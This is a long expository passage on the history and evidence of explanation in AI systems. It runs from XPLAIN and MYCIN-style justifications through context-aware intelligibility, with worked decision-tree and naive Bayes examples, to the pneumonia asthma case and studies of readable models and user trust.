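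When a physician asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN went back up the tree to build an answer. In the sample session, the answer is short because the physician has just asked the same question about potassium. It consists of three statements: the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity; high calcium also increases automaticity; and so, as with low potassium, the system reduces the dose if it observes high calcium. The first statement comes from the goal above the step, the second from the facts that matched the principle, and the third from the filled-in method. The full answer about potassium also mentions fibrillation and the effect of digitalis itself.

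This justification cites the facts XPLAIN used to derive the step, so it gives the actual reasons the step is in the program rather than a rationale written afterwards. Those facts could still be wrong if the medical literature was wrong or if someone entered them incorrectly.

The assurance also stops short of the numbers. In another example that Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, prints, a patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, and the program multiplies the dose by a constant of 0.8:

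$$0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20.$$

The causal model explains why the dose should be lowered, but not why it should be lowered by a fifth. Its links had no weights, and XPLAIN prompted the developer for any numbers the program needed. The size of an effect was therefore a matter of judgement, with no reason recorded for it.

Having to state reasons also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a sensitivity, like high calcium. The principle for anticipating toxicity required that the effects of the finding and the drug at least add up, and myxedema did not meet this requirement. Swartout and his colleagues went back to the literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. Myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that calculated excretion. A trace of the old program would have reported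 the faulty step accurately without showing that it was a mistake.

XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program but not all of it. Swartout had originally planned to draw up the record by hand, because getting a computer to write a program seemed too hard. He came to think that most of the work lay in setting out the knowledge, and that once someone had done this well enough to explain the program, generating it took little extra work.

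### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout continued this work with Paris and Moore in the Explainable Expert Systems project, which Preece places in the early 1990s and sums up in three principles. First, the developers kept the facts and terms of a field separate from the procedures for solving problems in it. Second, the transformations that turned both into a working program recorded the reasons for each design decision. Third, users reached this record through a dialogue, in which the system interpreted a question such as "why?" in context and planned a reply in ordinary language. The third principle went furthest beyond MYCIN, where typing WHY again only moved the explanation up one more goal.

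Preece doubts that the record was what users most needed. Some of the decisions in it made the program easier to maintain, which matters to developers, and he considers NEOMYCIN's imitation of a physician's reasoning more relevant to users. His objection is fair for maintenance decisions, but a user asked the question about surgery in the 1979 trial, and the reason for checking calcium is also a design decision. Users need the medical part of the record, and XPLAIN already marked the bookkeeping steps so that it could leave them out.

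### What justifications did to users

Swartout argued from sample dialogues, but Ye and Johnson tested kinds of explanation experimentally in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995). In a laboratory, twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered a trace of its reasoning, a justification, or an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes to the conclusions the most.

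This supports Clancey and Swartout on the kind of explanation people want, but the study was small and measured only acceptance. Ye and Johnson expect the result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive justification could also do the most damage in those fields, because users have little else to check the advice against. Persuasion was an open aim of the research at the time. Wallis and Shortliffe list persuading users that unexpected advice is appropriate among the functions of a good explanation.

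*The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* reports a larger experiment that raises the same issue. In it, 146 insolvency professionals worked on a complex case with a fully functioning system. They were more likely to follow its recommendations when explanations were available, which improves their decisions only where the system's judgement is better than theirs.

The wider evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the research and concluded that well-designed explanations had improved users' performance, learning and opinion of the system. They also found that people don't use explanations that are too much effort to get, so a system should show them automatically or put them behind a link, and fit them to the case at hand. They explained the appeal of justifications using Stephen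 Toulmin's model of argument, in which evidence supports a claim only through a general principle that may itself need backing. A trace gives the evidence and the rule but not the backing, which was missing from the tetracycline rule.

### Preece's lessons and the dual system

Preece draws five lessons from this period for machine learning. Developers should design explanation into a system from the start and expect users and developers to need different explanations. An explanation should be a dialogue and cover both what a system knows and how it uses that knowledge. Finally, explanations for users should resemble the way human experts reason, while developers need a record of the reasons behind the design.

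The first three could guide the design of almost any system. The last two are harder to apply to a neural network, because it doesn't store its knowledge separately from how it uses that knowledge, and no designer had reasons for its weights. Preece proposes to deal with this through a dual system, which pairs the network with an explicit model of the relevant part of the world. A generator, playing the role that the compiler had in Explainable Expert Systems, would build both parts from training data, expert knowledge and a specification of the explanations that users will need. A separate module would answer users' questions by drawing on either part or both.

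How much this restores depends on what goes into the explicit model. In Preece's simplest example, an image classifier highlights the regions of a picture that counted most towards its answer, and the explicit model is empty. The system can then show its evidence but cannot give reasons for relying on it. A richer version borrows a method from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez in which experts mark in advance which inputs are relevant to which answers, and training steers the network towards those inputs. The system can then justify its use of an input, because a person decided that it was relevant and could say why.

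Preece also wanted the explicit model to hold causal knowledge, as the domain model did in XPLAIN, but he thought it unclear how best to connect this knowledge to the network. This is the proposal's weak point, because a network gets its weights from data. A causal model placed beside it might describe the same subject correctly and still have nothing to do with how the network reached its answer. XPLAIN did not have this problem because it derived its program from the causal facts. When Preece wrote, the framework was largely conceptual. His group had assembled some components by hand to judge from camera images whether city traffic was congested. These included a separate detector that counted cars, which could support the classifier's answer but not show what the classifier had based it on.

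### When nobody chose the relation

Some written rules resemble learned relations in that nobody knows why they hold. Clancey reports that Szolovits and Pauker classify causal rules by how well people understand the causal link. The lowest level consists of empirical associations, which are correlations for which nobody knows the process. Physicians follow some rules of this kind, and even a perfect design record would show only that the pattern holds. Relations that a computer learns from data all start at this level too, but nobody considered each one before it went into the program, as someone did with the written rules.

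In 1983, Swartout considered working out the reasons for an ordinary program afterwards, by having a system analyse the finished code and reconstruct the principles behind it. He saw two obstacles. The analyser would need as much knowledge of the field as XPLAIN had needed to write the program, and more than one reconstruction might fit. With a learned relation, the ambiguity is worse. Heavy debt might predict default in the bank's records because indebted people have nothing to spare when their income drops, or because the bank used to charge indebted customers higher interest, which pushed them into default. Both histories could produce the same weight of 5 in the learned loan formula, but the second is a poor reason to refuse anyone a loan. An explanation method that uses only the formula can't distinguish between them.

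Another is to record where the relation came from. Preece mentions a technique by Koh and Liang that estimates how much individual training cases affected a prediction, so the bank could find the past borrowers who did most to raise an applicant's score. In *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) ask more broadly for explanations to include provenance, meaning what knowledge a system relied on and how its makers obtained it, and causal information where the literature or experts can supply it. In the loan case, provenance might reveal that the records date from the years of higher interest rates. That would give someone grounds to doubt the weight, which they couldn't get from the weight alone. But knowing the origin of a relation doesn't make it valid, and the causal information still has to come from outside the system.

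The most useful reply may be Clancey's own revised view of justification. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues saw a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993, he thought people could find any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances changed. He preferred to speak of a design rationale, which should state what was wrong with the previous version of a model, given how people had used it.

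People can write a rationale of this sort even if nobody chose the weights, because they still choose the training data, the inputs, the outcome to predict and the limit above which the bank refuses. They can also record why they changed a model that had learned something harmful. If developers find that their model predicts a lower risk of dying for pneumonia patients with asthma, and they decide to override it, they can give their reason for the change even though the model learned that relation from data without anyone choosing it.

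## An exercise detector: the same user questions put to rules and to learned models

MYCIN's users typed in the facts themselves, so they knew what information the program used. Users of a context-aware system often don't know this, because the system collects its inputs through sensors and acts on them without being asked. For example, a phone may silence itself because it has inferred that its owner is in a library. The owner may not notice that this has happened, let alone know what information the phone used.

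Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that such systems must make clear to their users "what they know, how they know it", and how they are acting on it. Their simplest example is a thermostat that displays its target temperature. If the room is hot and the setting is reasonable, the owner can infer that the cooling has broken down. Without the display, the thermostat would work just as well, but she couldn't tell a fault from a bad setting. One number is enough because she already knows roughly what a thermostat does.

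Bellotti and Edwards were replying to a framework by Anind Dey and two colleagues, which separated applications from the components that sense and infer. They objected that an application with no information about how its inputs were produced can't explain them. They also doubted that machines could reliably infer what people want, so they wanted users to have control as well as explanations. If there is slight doubt about what the user wants, the system may act but should be easy to correct. If there is significant doubt, it should ask for confirmation, and if it has no basis for a guess, it should offer a choice.

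### Accountable to whom

Bellotti and Edwards use "accountability" in their title in a different sense from the usual one in writing about AI. They wanted systems to disclose who was doing what, so that users would have to answer to one another. They argued that people are less likely to behave badly when others can see them. They describe a system at Apple that played a sound when somebody opened a public folder on a user's hard drive. Some users were disturbed to discover how often strangers looked through folders they had shared voluntarily.

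They were not entirely consistent about this, because in places they also call for the system itself to be accountable, meaning able to explain how it interprets a situation. In Mohseni and colleagues' survey, however, accountability concerns the organisation that runs an AI system. Showing a folder's owner who opened it makes the visitor answerable to the owner, but it doesn't make a bank answerable for refusing a loan. Accountability therefore seems to carry over from the earlier literature to the later one partly because both use the same word.

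Intelligibility kept its meaning better. Dey and Brian Lim, working at Carnegie Mellon University, later turned the general demand for it into a list of questions that a program could answer.

### Two rules, learned again

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) studied a detector that judged whether its wearer was exercising. Its users might ask the same four kinds of question as the refused loan applicant: Why, Why Not, What If and How To. "Why" here is closer to MYCIN's HOW than to its WHY, because it asks about the program's conclusion rather than a question the program asked.

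The detector began as two written rules based on inequalities. The researchers then used C4.5, a standard algorithm, to learn a decision tree from all 250 possible combinations of inputs and the output the rules gave for each. A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result leads to another test or to an output.

An invented detector of the same size shows how this works. Suppose it reads heart rate on a scale of 1 to 10, and pace and skin temperature on scales of 1 to 5, which makes 250 combinations. One rule reports exercise if pace is above 3, the other if heart rate is above 7. Between them, they report exercise in 145 of the 250 cases. C4.5 looks for the test that most reduces the uncertainty about the output, which it measures as entropy:

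$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of cases with exercise. At the start $p = 0.58$ and $H = 0.98$. Testing whether pace is above 3 puts 100 cases of pure exercise on one side and leaves 150 mixed cases on the other, and the average entropy falls to 0.53. Testing heart rate first would reduce it only to 0.68. C4.5 also adjusts for how finely a test divides the cases, but pace still comes first. Among the 150 mixed cases, testing whether heart rate is above 7 then separates the two outputs perfectly. The algorithm never tests skin temperature, because it makes no difference.

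A program can answer all four questions from the finished tree. The answers below are for a wearer with a pace of 2 and a heart rate of 5, whom the detector classifies as not exercising.

| Question | What the program does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Lists the tests on the path this case took | Pace is not above 3 and heart rate is not above 7 |
| Why not "exercising"? | Finds paths to that output and lists the conditions this case failed | Pace would have to be above 3, or heart rate above 7 |
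| What if heart rate were 8? | Runs the tree on the changed inputs | Exercising |
| How to get "exercising"? | Collects the paths that end in that output | Pace above 3, or pace up to 3 with heart rate above 7 |

These procedures need only a model that consists of tests, so they work equally well whether a person wrote the tests or a computer fitted the tree to data. The answers are also faithful, as MYCIN's traces were, because the program prints the path it followed.

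The learned tree gives the same outputs as the rules, but not always the same reasons. For a wearer with a pace of 2 and a heart rate of 9, the written rules give a one-line trace showing that heart rate is above 7. The tree's path adds that pace is not above 3. A slow pace is no evidence of exercise, and the output would have been the same at a higher pace. The condition appears only because C4.5 happened to test pace first. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism had a similar fault, since its condition on age was there to prevent a silly question. But a person had added that condition for a reason and could have explained it.

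### What the answers did for users

Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran two experiments on explanations of this kind, with 53 and 158 participants. Participants saw examples of the system at work, with or without explanations, and then took a test of their understanding. Why and Why Not explanations most improved participants' understanding of the system and their trust in it.

Being able to ask What If made no measurable difference. Someone trying to work out an unfamiliar system has to choose what to try, and each What If answer is one more example of inputs and an output. A Why answer shows which inputs mattered, which a person might otherwise need many examples to discover. What If would still be very useful to the refused loan applicant, because she already knows which change she has in mind.

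The experiments are good evidence that people can learn from answers that software generates from a learned tree. They are weaker evidence about typical machine learning, because C4.5 saw every possible case, and the written rules had labelled each one without error. The tree therefore never had to generalise to unseen cases, and it couldn't pick up a chance pattern in the records, such as a group of unusually fit wearers with low heart rates. If a user had asked why a limit had a particular value, the researchers who wrote the original rules could have answered. Nobody could answer in the same way for the bank's weight of 5, because nobody chose it.

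The trust result has a similar limit. The rules defined what counted as exercise, so the tree was never wrong by that standard, and any trust the explanations produced was deserved. The experiments couldn't show whether participants would have trusted a bad detector just as much.

The authors warned that their results might not extend to deep trees. As a tree gets deeper, the four questions become harder to answer at different rates. A tree with ten levels of tests can have 1,024 endings. A Why answer lists at most ten conditions, which is long but readable, whereas a How To answer may have to cover hundreds of paths. For Why Not, the program must pick one or two of those paths for comparison, and the user sees only the ones it picks.

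### Adding up evidence

Many context-aware systems use models that have no decision path to print. In 2010 Lim and Dey published the Intelligibility Toolkit, software that generates explanations from several kinds of model so that developers don't have to write them for each application. Its explanations cover the four questions above and four simpler ones: what the current output is, which inputs the system used, which other outputs are possible and how certain the system is. The toolkit also partly addresses Bellotti and Edwards's objection, because an application can request an explanation of an inference made elsewhere in the system.

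One of these models is naive Bayes, which estimates how common each piece of evidence is under each possible answer and multiplies the results. The multiplication becomes a sum if one takes logarithms. For a phone that has to decide whether it is hearing talking or music, the sum is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{talking}\mid x)}{P(\text{music}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{talking})}{P(\text{music})} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{talking})}{P(x_i\mid\text{music})}$$

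where $x$ is everything the phone has measured and each $x_i$ is one measurement. A positive total favours talking and a negative total favours music. Here is an invented case:

| Evidence | Share of talking samples | Share of music samples | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, before any evidence | 0.6 of all samples | 0.4 of all samples | +0.41 |
| Many short silences | 0.6 | 0.2 | +1.10 |
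| Wide range of pitches | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.69 |
| Loud | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.92 |

The contributions add up to about −0.1, which gives talking a probability of 47 per cent, so the phone reports music. The Why answer is the list of contributions, which shows that the volume and the range of pitches slightly outweighed the silences. To answer What If the sound had been quiet, the program replaces the last row. If quiet sounds make up 0.8 of the talking samples and 0.5 of the music samples, the probability of talking rises to 78 per cent.

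This answer is also faithful, because the sum is the calculation. It improves on MYCIN in one respect, which is that users can check its numbers. In this table, 0.6 means that 60 per cent of the talking samples contained many short silences, and a user who doubts this can go back to the recordings and count. A MYCIN certainty factor of 0.6 mixed likelihood with danger in proportions that nobody had recorded.

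But the user can't use the two kinds of answer in the same way. A path through a tree gives conditions that guarantee the output as long as they all hold. In a sum, how far one input can change without changing the output depends on all the others. "Why music?" is also an incomplete question when there are more than two possible answers. The silences count against music when the alternative is talking, but they might count for it when the alternative is background noise. The program has to compare music with one alternative or average over several, and the reasons it lists depend on that choice.

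Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the answer is given. Suppose the phone also measures the length of pauses, which is nearly the same thing as the number of silences, and adds another +1.10 for it. The probability of talking rises from 47 to 73 per cent and the phone changes its answer, although the pauses provide almost no new information. A Why answer would then present the silences and the pauses as two separate reasons. MYCIN could double-count fever and a high white cell count in the same way, and each line of its explanation looked sound too.

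### One phone application, three kinds of model

*Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* describes Laksa, a prototype in which Lim and Dey used the toolkit. Laksa tells a person's friends, family and colleagues whether that person is available. Written rules determine availability from six factors, including place, movement, sound and who is asking. A decision tree trained on several people's activities infers movement from the phone's motion sensor, and a naive Bayes model infers whether the sound around the phone is talking, music or background noise. Users choose their questions from the same menu whether they are asking about the rules, the decision tree or the naive Bayes model.

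The designers had to present the answers in different ways. For availability, a list of the conditions in the rule was enough. For movement, they drew the phone at an angle and marked the limits from the decision tree on the drawing, so a user could see that the phone was tilted too far to count as cycling. For sound, a bar chart showed how strongly each measurement counted for or against an answer.

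The designers also had to find words for the measurements. Experts had written MYCIN's conditions in medical vocabulary, but the sound model's inputs came from signal processing. The designers renamed "spectral entropy" as "pitch pureness" and "low-energy frame rate" as "periods of silence", and they rescaled many of the numbers. Some inputs had no everyday equivalent, such as a set of coefficients that describe the shape of a sound's spectrum, and the designers left them out to keep the explanations short. The model still used these inputs in its calculation. In the sample answer to why the sound isn't talking, "hidden features" come first among the factors that favoured music, so the user learns that something counted heavily but not what it was.

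The designers offered What If only for availability. A program can easily compute what the sound model would conclude if the spectral entropy were higher, but users couldn't act on the answer because people don't notice or control such inputs. The question therefore carried over to the learned model technically, but it was useless there. This depends more on the choice of inputs than on learning. A written rule about spectral entropy would have the same problem, while a learned loan formula that uses debt and income gives answers that an applicant can act on.

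*Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that some users who wanted to know how an application would behave in a new situation asked What If, while others acted out the situation and then read the Why answer. Someone who asks Why may just want to see the current inputs. The list of questions is therefore a useful specification for developers but not a reliable guide to which explanation a particular person needs. Lim and colleagues still apply it to machine learning generally. Their Why answer is a trace for rule-based systems and, for other models, a list of how much each input contributed.

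### When the system is unsure

The exercise detector showed no uncertainty in its output, but when a phone is 53 per cent sure that it hears music, its designers have to decide whether to show users that uncertainty. Lim and Dey later ran a large controlled study of this problem with two applications, one that inferred location and one that recognised sounds. Explanations improved people's impression of an application when its certainty was high, but could harm it when certainty was low. According to the summary of this result in *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), showing high uncertainty lowers trust even if the system has behaved correctly.

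If the percentages are accurate, a phone that reports 53 per cent certainty will be wrong about 47 times in a hundred, so a user who becomes wary after seeing the figure has learned something true, even if the phone was right on that occasion. The loss of trust is a problem for a company that wants people to keep using its application, but not for someone who relies on the output. The result is more troubling if the percentages are unreliable, as they are when naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice.

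This uncertainty can come from a rule's input as well as from learning, even when the rule itself is perfectly clear. Laksa infers place by checking whether an estimated position falls within a region that the user has named. This involves no learned model of the user's habits, but the position estimate can still be off by a wide margin. MYCIN used certainty factors to handle the same problem when physicians were unsure of their observations.

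Wang and colleagues tried another way of handling uncertain inputs. In one of their examples, a model rates a wine's quality, and the alcohol measurement may be off by one percentage point. The ordinary explanation attributes +2.5 of the score to alcohol. Their alternative reduces this to +1.3 and attributes more to inputs that are known more exactly, raising sulphur dioxide, for instance, from 0.9 to 1.4. In their user study, showing the uncertainty helped people understand the system but slowed them down and did not improve their decisions. Attributing less to the uncertain inputs improved trust, confidence and decisions.

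This adjustment seems to improve decisions but make the explanation less faithful, since the model may have relied on alcohol as much as before. Wang and colleagues answer that an explanation should fit the model across all the values the true measurement might have had, and by that standard the adjusted explanation fits better. Their standard is more reasonable for someone asking how the wine would score if measured again than for someone asking what the model did with the number it was given. They also tested a version that trains the model itself to rely less on uncertain inputs, which seems better because the explanation then changes along with the computation it describes.

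Explanations can lower trust in an accurate system as well. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment in which participants worked with classifiers that were right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation to the best classifier lowered participants' reported trust, whether the explanation was faithful or random. The paper suggests that this happened because people expected the machine to reason as a human would, and even the faithful explanations showed them statistical relations instead of causes. With the 76 per cent classifier, only the random explanations lowered reported trust significantly. Participants' behaviour, unlike their reported trust, did differ with the best classifier, as they followed its recommendations more often when its explanations were faithful.

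An accurate explanation can lower trust, so a better measure is how often people accept a system's wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses this measure for language models, AI systems that produce text. Participants who had no idea how to solve a problem judged the model's answers much more accurately when they saw some account of its reasoning than when they saw only the solution. An explanation that gave points for and against the answer also made them less likely to accept a wrong one. Laksa's bar chart also showed evidence on both sides, with some factors favouring music and the fluctuation in pitch favouring talking.

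## Pneumonia risk: reading what a model learned

The exercise detector learned from cases that two written rules had labelled without error. Hospital records are harder to learn from because they show how patients fared under the care they received, so a model can fit them closely and still be dangerous to follow.

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home, which costs far less. One of the researchers was Bruce Buchanan, who had helped build MYCIN. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, described the ideal model as one with only a few inputs, whose prediction a physician could work out on paper.

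*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network with about 600 weights and a program that learned if-then rules. The data came from 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. Each record held 46 facts, such as the patient's age, blood pressure and whether they had asthma. The team fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

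A typical learned rule predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side. The team called these strengths certainty factors, as in MYCIN, but a computer calculated them from the records. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes a version in which a rule that was right about 98 of the 100 patients it covered would get (98 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 0.97, which anyone with the records could check.

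### The asthma rule

On one of the project's datasets, the program learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this was a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A physician who used the rule to decide who could stay at home would have denied asthma patients the care that was keeping more of them alive.

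The neural network had learned from the same records, so the researchers were sure it had picked up the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, the network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the mistake was a single negative weight, which a person could set to zero or make positive.

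This account comes from a member of the project some twenty years later, and neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule. But the 1997 paper makes the story plausible. In it, Cooper and colleagues warn that it is difficult to see what a trained network has learned or to add medical knowledge to it. They also state that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would have a very low risk at home too, because their records covered only hospital patients and a trial that sent people home at random would have been unethical. That assumption fails for asthma patients. The researchers had already identified the general weakness, but they needed a readable rule to see which patients it would harm.

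### Risk as a sum of curves

Caruana and colleagues later went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model that includes pairwise terms:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, each $x_j$ is one fact about the patient and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. Each function $f_j$ converts one fact into points that raise or lower the total, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of facts. The learned loan formula is a simple case in which every function is a straight line and there are no pairs. A curve for age can show risk staying flat up to 50 and climbing steeply after 66, which a single weight can't. Such models are called explainable boosting machines in the best-known software for fitting them, and Amsterdam later chose one for its welfare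 risk model.

The computer builds the curves using a process called boosting. It starts from the constant and fits a very small decision tree, using only one input, to the remaining errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve, then moves to the next input, cycling through all the inputs many times. Because each tree uses a single input, all the trees for age add up to one age curve made of small steps. The computer then looks for pairs of inputs that account for the remaining errors, and keeps as many as improve its predictions on data it has not yet used. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The researchers repeated the fitting on 100 random samples of the records, averaged the results, and drew error bars showing how much each curve varied between samples.

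Every curve was shifted so that its average over all patients was zero. A value above zero means more risk than average, and each extra point more than doubles the odds of dying. The table shows the scores for an invented 45-year-old man with pneumonia and asthma. The constant and the value for age follow the published model, and the other values are made up.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Constant (a risk of about 10 per cent) | −2.20 |
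| Age 45 | −0.27 |
| 24 breaths a minute | −0.20 |
| No cancer | −0.10 |
| Age and cancer together | −0.05 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Total | −3.12 |

The total corresponds to a risk of $1/(1+e^{3.12})$, or 4.2 per cent. If a physician asks why the risk is so low, the program can print the table sorted by size. This answer is as faithful as Laksa's list of contributions for a sound. Unlike naive Bayes, the additive model fits all its terms together, so two inputs that carry the same information tend to share the points between them.

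Caruana and colleagues found the asthma effect again, this time as a curve anyone could look at. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not noticed. They suspected the same cause as with asthma, since these patients may get care earlier and more intensively. The heart rate curve looked odd because it contained no patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The database had recorded both normal and unmeasured heart rates as zero.

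Some of the other shapes are harder to interpret. The risk from age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They suggest that the second may arise because physicians treat very old patients differently, but that it could also be an artefact of the model. The same kind of model fitted with smooth curves instead of small trees missed much of this detail and was less accurate. So a person can read the age curve exactly and still not know whether a feature of it comes from biology, hospital practice or the fitting method.

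A model's size limits how much of it people can read, as it did with MYCIN's 500 rules. The same researchers built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could look through a graph for every term, so they sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's predicted risk. One patient had a predicted 93 per cent chance of returning, and the largest contributions came from 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

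### Editing a curve

Suppose the hospital treats patients at home if their risk is below 5 per cent. The man in the example has a risk of 4.2 per cent, so he would go home. If a physician sets the asthma term to zero, his total rises to −2.82 and his risk to 5.6 per cent, so the hospital admits him. If she instead makes asthma add 0.30 to the total, his risk is 7.4 per cent.

She can justify having asthma raise his predicted risk, because it is a lung disease, but she can't justify the figure of 0.30 in the same way. Hardly any asthma patients in the records went without intensive treatment, so the data can't show how dangerous pneumonia would be for them at home. XPLAIN likewise could give a reason for reducing a dose but not for the size of the reduction. Once someone edits the curve, that part of the model is again a rule written by a person, with a number that rests on judgement.

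This correction would also lower the model's score on the usual test. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so those with asthma were at lower risk too, and the corrected model would predict their deaths less accurately. Caruana (2017) described an imaginary model trained on a million patients that does extremely well on test data, and said that a human expert must be able to understand and edit it before it is safe to use.

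Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model can be worse than editing the asthma curve. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining can change the curves for other inputs correlated with it. Many people with asthma wheeze, and some also have a diagnosis of chronic lung disease. Suppose wheezing counted for −0.05 in the original model. After retraining without asthma, it might count for −0.20, and the value for chronic lung disease might fall too. A wheezing asthma patient would then still get much of the false reduction in risk, but there would be no asthma curve to reveal it.

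Setting the term to zero in the finished model avoids this because the other curves don't change. But those curves may already have contained part of the effect. An editor therefore has to check every input related to asthma, and identifying those inputs takes medical knowledge that isn't in the graphs. Another remedy is to add an input that records the better care directly, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, so that asthma no longer stands in for it.

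Physicians could thus read the learned relation as easily as a rule in MYCIN, but they had to read it for a different purpose. Doubting a MYCIN rule meant doubting a specialist who had believed it and could defend it, whereas nobody on the pneumonia project believed that asthma protects people. There was a good explanation of why the relation held in the records, and that explanation was the reason not to act on it. A justification for a learned relation must therefore show both why it appears in the data and that it will still hold when people act on it.

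Whether a reader notices an error that the model learned from data also depends on what the reader expects. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what physicians know. A false relation that agreed with medical opinion would look like a sign that the model was working. Readability made it possible to find errors like the asthma rule, but readers could still miss others.

### Whether readable models help their users

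Experts found the asthma rule by examining a model before anyone used it. Most experiments have instead tested whether ordinary users make better decisions when they can see inside a model. The best known are the apartment-price experiments that Vaughan and Wallach ran with others. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives the full account of four experiments with 3,800 participants. The later ones help to explain why seeing inside the model made people worse at catching its large mistakes.

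The model added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom. The researchers therefore made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose predicted price was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower, more typical American prices, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

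The researchers suspected that seeing the weights distracted people from how odd the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again did worse than people using the black box when there was no message, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups when the message was shown.

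However, the same paper contains evidence in favour of readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading apartment by reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They point out that this would have been much harder with a black box. Seeing the weights helped the researchers find the model's weaknesses, although it hindered the people who were trying to price an apartment.

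Even a model with a simple form can become hard to follow. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 1,000 participants made more mistakes working out a supposedly interpretable model's output as the number of arithmetic steps grew.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. They could use predictions from an additive model with six inputs, such as temperature and time of day, and some could also see the model's curves. Some had to accept or reject the model's predictions as a whole, while others could adjust them. Letting people make small adjustments made them clearly more willing to use the model. Showing them the curves had a smaller effect that could have been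 chance. Participants who saw the curves were off by 108.75 bicycles on average, against 115.90 for the rest, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.09). The model's own average error was about 80, so most people would have done better to use its predictions unchanged.

People can learn to read the curves, at least on simple questions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, a 2026 paper, tested a newer kind of additive model in which the effect of one input can depend on a condition. After instruction, 25 people ranging from novices to experts answered 83.2 per cent of the warm-up questions correctly. However, the study was small, and answering a question about a graph is easier than noticing unprompted that the graph is wrong.

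The most worrying result comes from *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), in which participants judged eight cases with the help of an unfair model and varying amounts of explanatory material. Those who got the most material followed the model in 89.3 per cent of the cases it got wrong, compared with 75.3 per cent for the others. They also trusted it more than participants who got the least. The two groups with the most material were the most likely to call the model fair.

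None of these experiments asked specialists to search a model for faults before its release, which is how the asthma rule was found. The experiments are good evidence that we shouldn't expect a readable model to protect its everyday users. The evidence that such a model helps people who inspect it is mostly a handful of cases like this one, but the errors found in those cases were real.

### What readability costs in accuracy

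People often say that the pneumonia researchers gave up a great deal of accuracy for safety. The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

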